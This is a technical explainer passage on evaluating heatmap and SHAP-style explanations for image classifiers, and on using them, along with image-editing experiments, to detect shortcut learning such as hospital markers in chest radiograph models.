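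The blind-zone experiment instead tests whether a map highlights a region that cannot affect the output. A method should pass both kinds of test, because a map that highlights the whole image would always include the planted cue.

A correctly computed class activation map can still fail the planted-cue test, because each cell can depend on pixels outside the area it covers on the image. That is still a failure for a developer looking for shortcuts. A pass shows that a method can detect a cue under favourable conditions, but it is harder to generalise. A bright square is easier to find than a faint difference in texture, and the hospital will use a different network from the one trained on planted cues.

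### Repeat the explanation

The last test checks whether the heatmap changes when nothing important has changed. A developer can shift the radiograph by a few pixels, add faint noise or alter the brightness slightly, then confirm that the class score is nearly the same and compare the maps. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes two common measures, which are the largest and the average change in the explanation across a random sample of small changes to the image.

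Kokhlikyan and colleagues altered each input value of ten images by at most 0.02 and measured the largest resulting change in the explanation. For integrated gradients, the score was 0.289 with the trained Inception network and 0.318 after they randomised all its layers. The explanations were nearly as stable when the network had lost everything it had learned. Stability is therefore no evidence that an explanation reflects the model, and an edge detector, which ignores the model, would also do well on this test.

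A stricter check is to train the same architecture several times with different random starting weights and compare the maps for the same patients. If the networks are equally accurate but their maps differ, the method may be unreliable, or the networks may have learned to use different evidence, in which case faithful maps should differ. Deleting the disputed regions from the images and rerunning each network helps to tell these explanations apart. With SHAP, the developer also has to rule out sampling error by repeating the calculation on one network.

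In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods, including Grad-CAM but not SHAP, on two sets of chest radiographs, one for pneumothorax (air around the lung) and one for pneumonia. They checked how well the maps located the finding, whether the maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, and how well the maps agreed between retrained networks and between different architectures. Every method failed at least one of these four checks.

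Jaheen's mammography study shows that retraining still matters for newer networks. It measured how much more strongly Grad-CAM highlighted the lesion than the rest of the breast, and compared this ratio between dense and non-dense breasts after accounting for differences in the lesions and images. The result varied as much between training runs as between architectures, with a standard deviation of about 14% of the ratio in both cases. Someone who trains each architecture only once could easily mistake this variation for a difference between architectures. The result is also an average over many patients, and the map for a single patient may vary more.

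### What a pass establishes

If a method passes all the tests, its heatmaps depend on the trained weights and usually rank regions better than chance under the chosen fill, and the method can find a cue that a network is known to use. If the maps also stay similar after retraining, they are less likely to be an accident of one training run. Passing the tests is enough to justify using the method to look for problems in the tested network, provided the developer uses the same layer, baseline and software settings as in the tests.

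Passing these tests doesn't establish that the map for a particular patient is correct. Deletion results are usually averages, so a method can score well while failing on the unusual radiographs that people most want explained. People can also make heatmaps misleading on purpose, and the tests don't cover this.

A heatmap that passes these tests is not necessarily medically meaningful. If a network relies on a metal marker, a heatmap that highlights it should pass every test in this section. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* applied deletion, insertion and weight randomisation to 47 patients and describes the results as evidence of internal consistency, not of clinically meaningful structures.

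## How to explain a model's behaviour over a whole dataset

A heatmap explains only one prediction, even if it passes every test. To learn what a classifier relies on in general, a developer has to combine the explanations for many images. This only works if the combined numbers refer to the same thing in every image.

### Why the usual SHAP summary fails for pixels

The usual global summary of SHAP values is the mean absolute value of each feature,

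Iⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|,

where φⱼ(xᵢ) is the SHAP value of feature j for case i. Taking absolute values prevents a feature that adds 0.2 for half the patients and subtracts 0.2 for the rest from averaging to zero. The summary works for tables because a column called "age" holds the age of every patient.

A pixel doesn't have a fixed meaning across a dataset. The same pixel may show lung in one radiograph, a rib in another, and the diaphragm in a patient who didn't breathe in deeply. Its mean SHAP value shows how much that position mattered, but not what was there. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with photographs of ships. Heatmaps for individual photographs highlighted the wheelhouse, the sails or the bow, but the average heatmap highlighted only the centre of the image.

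Some images have features with a fixed meaning. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) studied infrared images of prostate tissue with ten channels, each of which measures absorption in one band of the spectrum. The paper ranked the bands by SHAP value, which was possible because a band measures the same quantity in every image. Networks trained on a single highly ranked band tended to be less sensitive to fine spatial detail.

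### Align the images and average the maps

If the images show the same body part, a developer can move the heatmaps onto a common anatomy before averaging them:

1. Compute each heatmap on the original radiograph, because the network was not trained on warped images. Keep the signs and units.
2. Mark the same landmarks in every radiograph, such as the tops of the lungs and the outer edges of the chest.
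3. Find the transformation that moves these landmarks to their positions in a reference chest.
4. Apply the transformation to the heatmap.
5. Average the transformed maps, and also map their standard deviation.

Stretching a region to twice its area doubles the sum of its SHAP values, so the software has to halve the value of each pixel there to preserve the total.

Averaging aligned maps works well for findings with a fixed location, such as an enlarged heart, but badly for nodules. If 100 patients each have one nodule in a different place, each nodule contributes only 1% of its attribution to the average, which shows a faint haze over both lungs. Alignment can also blur a metal marker that always sits in the same corner of the image, because the marker's position relative to the chest varies. It therefore helps to average the unaligned maps too.

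### Add up attributions by region

Segmentation software can outline the lungs, the heart and the border of each radiograph. The developer then adds up the attributions inside each outline. This gives every image the same short list of named features, so the usual SHAP summary can be used.

In a network with global average pooling, a region's contribution to the class score is the sum of the signed class activation map over that region, divided by the number of cells in the whole map. If the map's 100 cells sum to 150 and those over the left lung sum to 120, the left lung's cells contribute 1.2 of the 1.5 points by which the score exceeds its constant term. Some of that 1.2 may come from pixels outside the lung, because a cell in a late layer can depend on pixels beyond the area it covers.

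With SHAP, using the outlined regions as the players from the start is better than adding up the SHAP values of smaller parts. Treating several parts as one block can change their total, as it does in the partition explainer. Using a few large regions also makes exact calculation possible.

Large regions tend to receive more attribution because of their size. Lapuschkin and colleagues corrected for this when they studied a network learning to play the video game Breakout. They divided the mean attribution of an object's pixels by the mean over the whole frame, and tracked this ratio for the ball, the paddle and the tunnel during training. In a radiograph, lungs that cover 40% of the image and receive 60% of the positive attribution have a ratio of 1.5, while a marker that covers 1% and receives 10% has a ratio of 10.

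A yes-or-no measure can be enough to compare two models. Oh and colleagues recorded whether any of the most highlighted pixels in a Grad-CAM++ map fell on a tumour. This happened less often with the infrared network than with a network trained on ordinary stained slides of the same tissue.

### Explain named measurements or learned features

Another approach is to turn each image into a row of a table and explain a simpler model trained on that table. The columns can be named measurements, such as heart width, or numbers taken from a late layer of a neural network.

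Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionizing thyroid nodule diagnosis in Hashimoto’s thyroiditis*, used both. Their model classifies thyroid nodules as benign or malignant in patients with Hashimoto's thyroiditis, an autoimmune disease that makes nodules harder to judge on ultrasound. The procedure was:

1. Outline the nodule in each ultrasound image.
2. Calculate 1,561 measurements of its shape and texture with fixed formulas.
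3. Run the outlined region through a trained ResNet152 and record 256 numbers from its second-to-last layer.
4. Select the useful features with LASSO, a regression method that sets the coefficients of the others to zero.
5. Train a logistic regression on the selected features.
6. Compute SHAP values for the logistic regression and rank the features.

Of the 18 highest-ranked features, 13 were learned and 5 were measurements. The learned feature "DL-3" ranked first, and lower values of it raised the model's output.

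One of the measurements was the nodule's ratio of surface to volume. Higher values pointed towards malignancy, and the team suggests that they may reflect small lobes or spikes along the nodule's edge. A physician can look for these in the ultrasound image and disagree with the model. The physician can't check the learned feature DL-3 in this way, because it isn't clear from the name whether the feature responds to calcium deposits, a blurred edge or the settings of the ultrasound machine. The number 3 is only a position in a list, and a retrained network could have a quite different feature in that position. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the abstract nature of learned features remains a problem.

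They also present Grad-CAM maps, but a map for malignancy doesn't show what DL-3 responds to. The developer could take the gradients of DL-3 rather than of the class score. The resulting map would show where the feature responds, but still not what it responds to.

SHAP adds little to the coefficients of a logistic regression. On the scale of the class score, with hidden features filled in from a background set, the SHAP value of feature j is

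φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ),

where wⱼ is its coefficient and x̄ⱼ its average. The difficult part of the model is the ResNet152 that produced the features, and this calculation leaves it unexplained. A high rank also doesn't show that a feature is medically useful. The combined model's AUROC was 0.999 on the training data and 0.827 at other hospitals, so some of the features it relied on may have been specific to the training data.

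### Rank the last layer of a pooling network

The radiograph classifier already contains a simple model of this kind. Its last layer computes the effusion score from the means of 1,024 feature maps, so a developer can sort the maps by their effusion weights. But a large weight has little effect if the map's mean hardly varies between images. A map with a weight of 0.5 and means between 0 and 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.05, while one with a weight of only 0.1 but means between 0 and 2 can change it by 0.2.

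The SHAP formula for logistic regression also applies here, so the SHAP value of feature map k is wₖ(mₖ − m̄ₖ), where mₖ is the map's mean for this patient and m̄ₖ is its average over the background set. Averaging the absolute SHAP values over all patients gives a global ranking of the feature maps and takes only one forward pass per image.

The top entry might be "feature map 417", which is no more informative than DL-3. To find out what the map detects, the developer can:

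1. Collect the radiographs in which it responds most strongly and look at the highlighted areas.
2. Look at some moderate responses too, since the strongest ones may be unusual.
3. Measure how well the map overlaps with outlines of a suspected structure, such as chest tubes, across many images.
4. Erase the structure from some images and add it to others, and check whether the response follows.

Network Dissection, covered in the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), automates the third step for single filters. Its successor, Net2Vec, looks for weighted combinations of filters, because a concept may not correspond to a single filter.

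### When the average describes no image

All these summaries can hide a model that treats different images differently. Suppose a developer measures how much of the attribution lies on the border of 100 radiographs. It is 5% in 80 of them and 80% in the other 20. The mean is

(80 × 5% + 20 × 80%) / 100 = 20%,

which describes neither group. A network that put 20% on the border in every image would have the same mean, but its problem would be a different one. The first network ignores the border for most patients and relies heavily on it for a fifth of them.

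The median of 5% is even more misleading because it hides the smaller group. The standard deviation of 30 percentage points is a warning, and a histogram would show both groups, but only if the developer had thought to measure the border. If nobody knows which region to suspect, the software has to find groups of similar heatmaps.

### Group similar heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues do this with spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

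1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Calculate how similar each heatmap is to the others, and link it to its nearest neighbours.
4. Use the links to divide the heatmaps into clusters.
5. Look at the images and heatmaps in each cluster.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a common formula for the similarity of heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ:

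sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the border example, each heatmap can be reduced to two numbers, the percentages on the border and on the rest of the image. These are (5, 95) for one group and (80, 20) for the other. With σ = 20, the similarity is 1 within a group and less than one in a million between groups.

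The number of clusters comes from the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from these similarities. Each group with almost no links to the others produces one eigenvalue close to zero. Here two eigenvalues would be close to zero, with a large gap before the next, which indicates two clusters.

### The horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the method to a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that is not a neural network. They had trained it on the 9,963 photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007. It recognised horses in four ways. One cluster of heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two highlighted a source tag, a line of text naming where the picture came from. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag.

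The tag probably formed two clusters because one contained upright photographs and the other wide ones, so the tag appeared in different places once the heatmaps were made the same shape. Clusters therefore don't correspond exactly to the cues a model uses, and a person still has to look at them to recognise when two have the same cause.

The team confirmed the finding by editing photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" output, and pasting it onto a picture of a car changed the prediction from car to horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on a neural network trained for the same task.

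The neural network's aeroplane photographs are better evidence for clustering than the tag, which inspecting single heatmaps had already revealed. Software had padded these photographs to make them square, and the clusters showed that the network used the padding at the borders, which was mostly plain blue. The team had missed this when they checked heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

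### How reliable the clusters are

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, and the smallest groups, in which the misleading cue didn't match the label, had only 10. The method worked almost perfectly when the cue was background brightness. When the cue was the opacity of a watermark on photographs of faces, clustering assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with a bold watermark, but only 6 belonged there. When the cue was the person's gender, they found no usable clusters.

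Fully automatic clustering almost never worked, so the pair had to plot the heatmaps as points in two dimensions and draw the cluster boundaries by hand. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) had already added such plots to SpRAy. A developer who doesn't know the cue in advance would find it harder to tell which plot to trust.

Some clusters reflected other features, such as a black bar across some tissue images or the background colour behind a face. Delzer and Bender counted these clusters as unsuccessful because they were looking for a particular cue, but the networks may have used those features. Editing the images would have shown whether the networks did.

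These results are consistent with the horse study, where the tag appeared in a fifth of the horse photographs. They suggest that clustering finds common, visually simple cues and can miss a cue that affects only a few patients.

### Clustering SHAP values or Grad-CAM maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues computed their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the model's output back layer by layer, dividing each unit's amount among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a unit has 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, those inputs receive 4 and 2. Delzer and Bender used a method related to LRP, but they point out that any attribution method could in theory supply the maps.

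With SHAP, every image must have the same baseline and the same regions, for instance a fixed grid or the outlined organs. Superpixels that follow each image's own edges don't give comparable lists of values. Sampling error can blur the clusters because it accumulates over regions. With 100 regions and an independent standard error of 0.01 in each, two images with identical true SHAP values typically end up about 0.14 apart, the same distance that a real difference of 0.14 in one region would produce.

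Grad-CAM's 10 by 10 grid doesn't need to be shrunk before clustering. Dividing each map by its sum groups images by where the evidence lies, while leaving the maps unscaled also takes the strength of the evidence into account. But if a late layer places the evidence from a metal marker over the lung, images with the marker might not form a cluster.

A pooling network also allows clustering the 1,024 contributions wₖmₖ instead of the heatmaps. The contributions don't depend on position, so images with a tag in different corners could form one cluster if the tag triggers the same feature maps in each. Delzer and Bender likewise computed attributions at inner layers, and the choice of layer affected their results more than any other setting. A middle layer worked best for background brightness and later layers for most other cues.

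### Ask about concepts instead of places

Clusters still consist of heatmaps, so someone has to work out what the highlighted regions have in common. Concept-based methods start with a named concept and measure how it affects a class. The best known is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*:

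1. Collect images that show the concept, such as chest tubes, and a set of random images.
2. Record the activity of one layer for all of them.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets, and take the direction v perpendicular to its boundary.
4. For each image of the class, multiply the gradient of the class score at that layer by v. A positive result means that a small step towards the concept raises the score.
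5. Report the share of images with a positive result.
6. Repeat with other random images, typically 500 times, and discard the concept if the scores don't differ significantly from 0.5.

If the result is positive for 85 of 100 effusion images, the TCAV score is 0.85. At the last feature maps of a pooling network, the gradient is the same for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1. The developer has to choose an earlier layer to see any variation between patients.

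Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on several networks, using photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras with captions written into them. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions gave a rough measure of how much it relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched this measure. The team also showed 50 people heatmaps from two gradient-based methods. They correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment didn't include SHAP or Grad-CAM.

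Kim and colleagues used concept scores to examine a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the score was relatively high for a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2. The network also often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. A heatmap of one eye could have highlighted the aneurysms, but it would not have shown that they influenced the whole class.

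*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) identifies two main gaps in TCAV. TCAV doesn't show where the network detects a concept, and it counts only the signs of the concept's effects, so "grass" and "dimples" could have the same score for golf balls even if dimples contributed far more.

### Combine concepts with heatmaps

Visual-TCAV fills both gaps. It subtracts the average activity for random images from the average for the concept's examples, then averages the result over all positions. This leaves one weight pₖ for each feature map. The concept map is

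C(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ pₖAₖ(i, j)),

which is a class activation map with weights for a concept instead of a class. To measure the concept's contribution, De Santis and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the feature maps, weight the results by the concept, and count them only where the concept map is active. Averaging over, say, 200 zebra photographs gives a global value for "striped".

In an experiment where the correct explanation was known, this method's explanations matched it more closely than TCAV's did. The contributions of different concepts don't add up to the prediction, because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap.

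*GCAV* (2025) combines concept directions from several layers before drawing these maps. In its examples, the map for "striped" concentrates more on the zebra's body. That makes the map more plausible, but a few pictures are weak evidence that it is more faithful to the model.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to collect examples by hand. The software generates a list of visual attributes for each class, finds them in the images with a segmentation model, and builds a concept direction from the segments. It then makes a map for each concept, sums the map's values, and averages the sums over all images of a class. This could show, for example, that blue eyes are important for "Siberian husky" in general. The maps work only for convolutional networks so far.

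This automation makes *ConEx* less suitable for finding shortcuts. It starts from attributes that describe the class and keeps those that occur often and cover the object well, so it is unlikely to yield a metal marker as a concept for effusion. A developer who doesn't know what to look for is better off clustering heatmaps first. Once a cluster reveals the marker, TCAV can measure how consistently the marker influences the class score.

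## How developers use heatmaps to find shortcuts

A heatmap can suggest that a network uses a shortcut, but confirming it takes an experiment. Two studies of chest radiographs used both heatmaps and experiments to examine DenseNet-121 networks. One started from class activation maps and the other from expected gradients, which estimate SHAP values.

### Hospital markers in pneumonia radiographs

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They kept radiographs from Indiana University's patient network as an outside test. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai:

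| Source | Radiographs | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 1.0% |

The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from the two training hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. In Indiana it was 0.815, with a wide confidence interval (0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 radiographs there showed pneumonia.

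The combined AUROC can exceed both separate ones because, at these rates, nearly three quarters of the patient pairs used to calculate it consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A model can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUROC of 0.861.

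The team trained another network to identify the hospital each radiograph came from. It was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai radiographs and 95.6% of those from Indiana. The study's class activation maps explain this hospital network, so they show how a network can tell hospitals apart but are only indirect evidence of what the pneumonia network used.

In individual radiographs, the 7 by 7 heatmaps highlighted the metal marker, but other parts of the image also indicated the hospital. In 100 NIH radiographs, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the hospital with a probability of at least 95%.

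Zech and colleagues subtracted the average from each printed map to make the marker stand out. If each of the 49 cells adds 0.1 to the hospital's score and the marker adds another 0.5 in one cell, the marker accounts for 0.5 of 5.4 points, or 9%. Subtracting the average of 0.11 leaves 0.49 in the marker's cell and a slightly negative value in every other cell, so the printed map shows the marker but not the source of the other 91%.

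The best evidence about the pneumonia networks needed no heatmap. The team drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and 5% with pneumonia overall. Only the split of the cases between the hospitals differed:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, training hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
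| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on patients from the training hospitals and the worse they did on patients in Indiana. This shows that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, but not which cue they used to identify the hospital. The team did not erase the marker and measure the pneumonia score again, so the marker's contribution is unknown.

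### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 radiographs

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, edited the cues they suspected of being shortcuts. They worried about networks trained on positive radiographs from one source and negative ones from another, because any difference between the sources then predicts the label. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explains that research teams publish instructions for building their networks instead of the trained networks. The three therefore built their own copies, and their results apply to the published networks only as far as the copies resemble those networks.

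One dataset combined 408 radiographs of COVID-19 patients, taken from scientific papers and websites, with the 112,120 NIH radiographs. The other came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 images from a COVID-19 collection and 96,270 from an older collection at one hospital.

DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on the first dataset had an AUROC of 0.992 when tested on that dataset, but only 0.76 on the second. For networks trained on the second dataset, AUROC fell from 0.995 on that dataset to 0.70 on the first. Since 0.5 is chance, the fall to 0.76 removes about half of the networks' advantage over guessing. Taking both groups from one region had not prevented the problem.

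A drop in performance at a new hospital can have causes other than shortcuts. For example, the patients whose radiographs came from scientific papers may have had more visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The team therefore counted Spanish radiographs as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and also tried simpler networks. The performance gap remained in both cases.

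They then computed expected gradients, with COVID-negative training images as the background set. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should. Many also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the images, the image edges, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. DeGrave and colleagues describe methods of this kind as guaranteed to credit important pixels and not unimportant ones. That is too strong, because the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers this method and the search for spurious features. The edits were therefore necessary:

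| Edit | Log odds of COVID-19 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | −13.86 to −0.01 | 0.0001% to 50% |
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 10.00 to 4.37 | 99.995% to 98.8% |
| Shoulders in a negative image move to the top corners | −11.24 to −4.77 | 0.001% to 0.8% |

In a network with a sigmoid output, the class score is the log odds. None of these edits changed the label at a threshold of one half, so a developer who counted only label changes would have missed all three effects.

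As a control, the team repeated the edits with 1,000 random patches of the same size. No random swap lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did. For each of the two edits to negative images, four random patches raised the score more. At least in these examples, the marker and the shoulders therefore affected the score much more than random patches typically did.

The team also trained generative networks to make negative radiographs look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks changed the brightness of the lungs, which can be a real sign of the disease, but also the markers and the image borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so they relied on at least some of these changes, but this test can't separate the effect of the lungs from that of the markers.

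Even the AUROC of 0.76 may partly depend on shortcuts. The difference in patient position existed in both datasets, and networks could also recognise the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. Accuracy doesn't fall when a shortcut works in both places, so a good result at another hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts.

### Confirm a suspicion by editing the image

The two studies suggest this procedure:

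1. Draw heatmaps for images from every source, including those the network classifies correctly. Write down the suspected cue and whether it should raise or lower the score.
2. Remove the cue from images that have it and add it to images that don't. Swapping it between real images avoids some of the problems of an artificial fill.
3. Measure the change in the class score, and compare it with the effect of equally large edits elsewhere.
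4. Repeat this on many images, and report how often the score moves as predicted and how often the label changes.
5. Test the network on images without the cue, or on a set where the cue is equally common with and without the disease.
6. Correct the training data, retrain the network and start again, since the new network may have learned another shortcut.

For the sixth step, DeGrave and Janizek recommend in their Physics World interview that every hospital contribute both positive and negative cases. Clinicians should also help identify possible confounders before training.

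A large change in the score in the third step is good evidence that the cue matters, but a small change is harder to interpret. After the marker is erased from an NIH radiograph, dozens of other areas would still identify the hospital, so the score might hardly change even though the network relies on the hospital. The fifth step can reveal this reliance, provided that hospital and disease are not correlated in the test set.

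### When the developer knows what to look for

In both cases, the researchers already suspected that the source of an image could predict its label. To test whether heatmaps reveal a shortcut to people who don't already suspect it, researchers can plant a cue and train a network to rely on it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in their training photographs onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When the network was then shown pictures of only sky or bamboo, it labelled 97% of them as the animal paired with that background. The team tested 15 attribution methods, including Kernel SHAP and expected gradients but no class activation maps, and measured the structural similarity between each method's maps and two reference maps.

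One reference map marked the whole background equally. Kernel SHAP scored 0.58 against it and expected gradients scored 0.63, while unrelated noise scored almost zero. A second reference map gave more weight to the parts of the background that the method highlighted when no animal was present. All the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this map, including two that had scored below 0.1 against the first, so the scores depend heavily on the reference. Still, most of the heatmaps marked the background, which is a large and obvious cue.

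Fifty-four people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw predictions with maps from plain gradients, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. For the model that relied on the background, the median rating was 2 with plain gradients, 3 with integrated gradients and 2 with SmoothGrad. Most testers noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

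In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with less obvious cues. They used hand radiographs labelled by stage of growth, knee radiographs labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to images of other classes changed more than 85% of the predictions to that class, and as normal if it changed less than 10%.

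The hand radiographs gave these similarities between the heatmap and a map of the cue alone:

| Cue and network | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, network uses it | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, network ignores it | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, network uses it | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag even in networks that did not use it, so a highlighted marker may not be a shortcut the network uses. For the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag better when the network did not use it (0.76) than when it did (0.71). Guided backpropagation, which fails randomisation tests, located the tag best, perhaps because a tag has sharp edges.

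The blur was hard to find with heatmaps, even for someone looking for it. TCAV, which tests named concepts, detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them and gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it missed the blur.

### When the cue is unknown

A developer who doesn't know about a tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the maps of normal and tag-dependent networks on untagged images. For hand radiographs, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that the maps would not reveal the shortcut to the developer.

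That conclusion is less certain than it sounds for the first three methods, because values of 0.2 to 0.4 count as weak similarity in the paper. The maps did differ between the two networks. But a developer normally has only one network, and a map of a clean image can't mark a tag that isn't there, so the developer would have to notice that the map looks wrong and guess why.

The paper's user study tested this more directly. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely not recommended) to 5 (definitely recommended). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues and gave the other no warning. The median ratings were:

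| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the heatmaps lowered the shortcut model's median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference. A warning didn't lower that rating further. Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the model.

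Neither study showed users SHAP or class activation maps, and participants judged dog breeds, so the ratings may not carry over to radiologists or to developers who know their data. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some types of explanation may be effective. It proposes a way to compare all types when the cue is unknown.

Software that searches for cues has similar difficulties. Adebayo and colleagues cut images into segments to use as candidate concepts, but this isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur. Clustering the heatmaps, however, did pick out the source tag in the horse photographs.

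### Shortcuts that a faithful map cannot show

Even a completely faithful heatmap cannot reveal some shortcuts, because the cue is in the same place as the evidence a doctor would use. Suppose one ward's scanner makes lungs look slightly brighter, and most of that ward's patients have pneumonia. A network that uses this brightness to predict pneumonia relies on pixels in the lungs, so a faithful map highlights the lungs, as it would for a network that recognises the disease itself.

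Heatmaps can also fail to reveal shortcuts based on patient position. In the COVID-19 study, the highlighted heart and diaphragm looked suspicious because radiologists don't routinely use them to assess that disease. But a network for detecting cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) should respond to the heart. The same map would therefore look reassuring even if the network used the heart's apparent size to infer the direction of the X-ray beam, and from that how ill the patient was.

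Other shortcuts are spread over the whole image. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient radiographs from emergency ones without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so identifying the department could help the network predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so air looked white. They noticed this by looking through the radiographs themselves.

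SHAP has no special advantage here. If any one of 49 regions is enough to reveal the inverted colours, each region gets 1/49 of the credit, or about 2%. The resulting map is faint and even, and hiding any single region changes nothing. The developer has to edit the property instead of a place:

| Suspected cue | What a faithful heatmap shows | A more direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Marker or arrow | The marker or arrow | Swap it between images |
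| Patient position | The shoulders, heart or diaphragm | Move the region, or compare patients in the same position |
| Brightness or texture of an organ | The organ | Change the brightness or texture and leave the anatomy alone |
| Colour scheme or image processing | A diffuse pattern | Convert all images to one format, or train a network to name the source |

Oh and colleagues used tests of this kind in their 2026 study of infrared images of prostate tissue. Networks trained to detect tumours in these images were right for 76.4% of the test images, compared with 83.9% for networks trained on ordinary stained images of the same tissue, even though the infrared images contained more information.

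The team altered colour, texture and shape in turn and measured how much the predictions changed. For the infrared networks, where "colour" means the balance between the ten infrared bands, colour accounted for 79% of the total response and texture for 1%. They then shrank each image until only its average spectrum remained and retrained the networks. Accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points for stained images but by less than half a point for infrared ones, which showed that the infrared networks were making almost no use of tissue structure.

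There had been a hint of this in the Grad-CAM++ maps, which overlapped with tumours less often for the infrared networks. But no highlighted region could have shown that the networks relied on an average over the whole image. The average spectrum reflects the chemistry of the tissue and predicts tumours fairly well in new patients, so it isn't a pure shortcut like a hospital tag. It is less reliable when a tumour fills only a small part of the image, because the surrounding tissue then dominates the average. The infrared networks missed such tumours much more often than the networks trained on stained images did.

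## Whether heatmaps locate disease and reveal wrong predictions

A physician reading one patient's radiograph usually has only the prediction and the heatmap, while a developer who distrusts the heatmap can edit the image and run the network again. The heatmap could still help the physician by pointing to the lesion, or by alerting them to a wrong prediction when it highlights something irrelevant. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes the second hope, that physicians could see whether a model focuses on the areas they would examine themselves.

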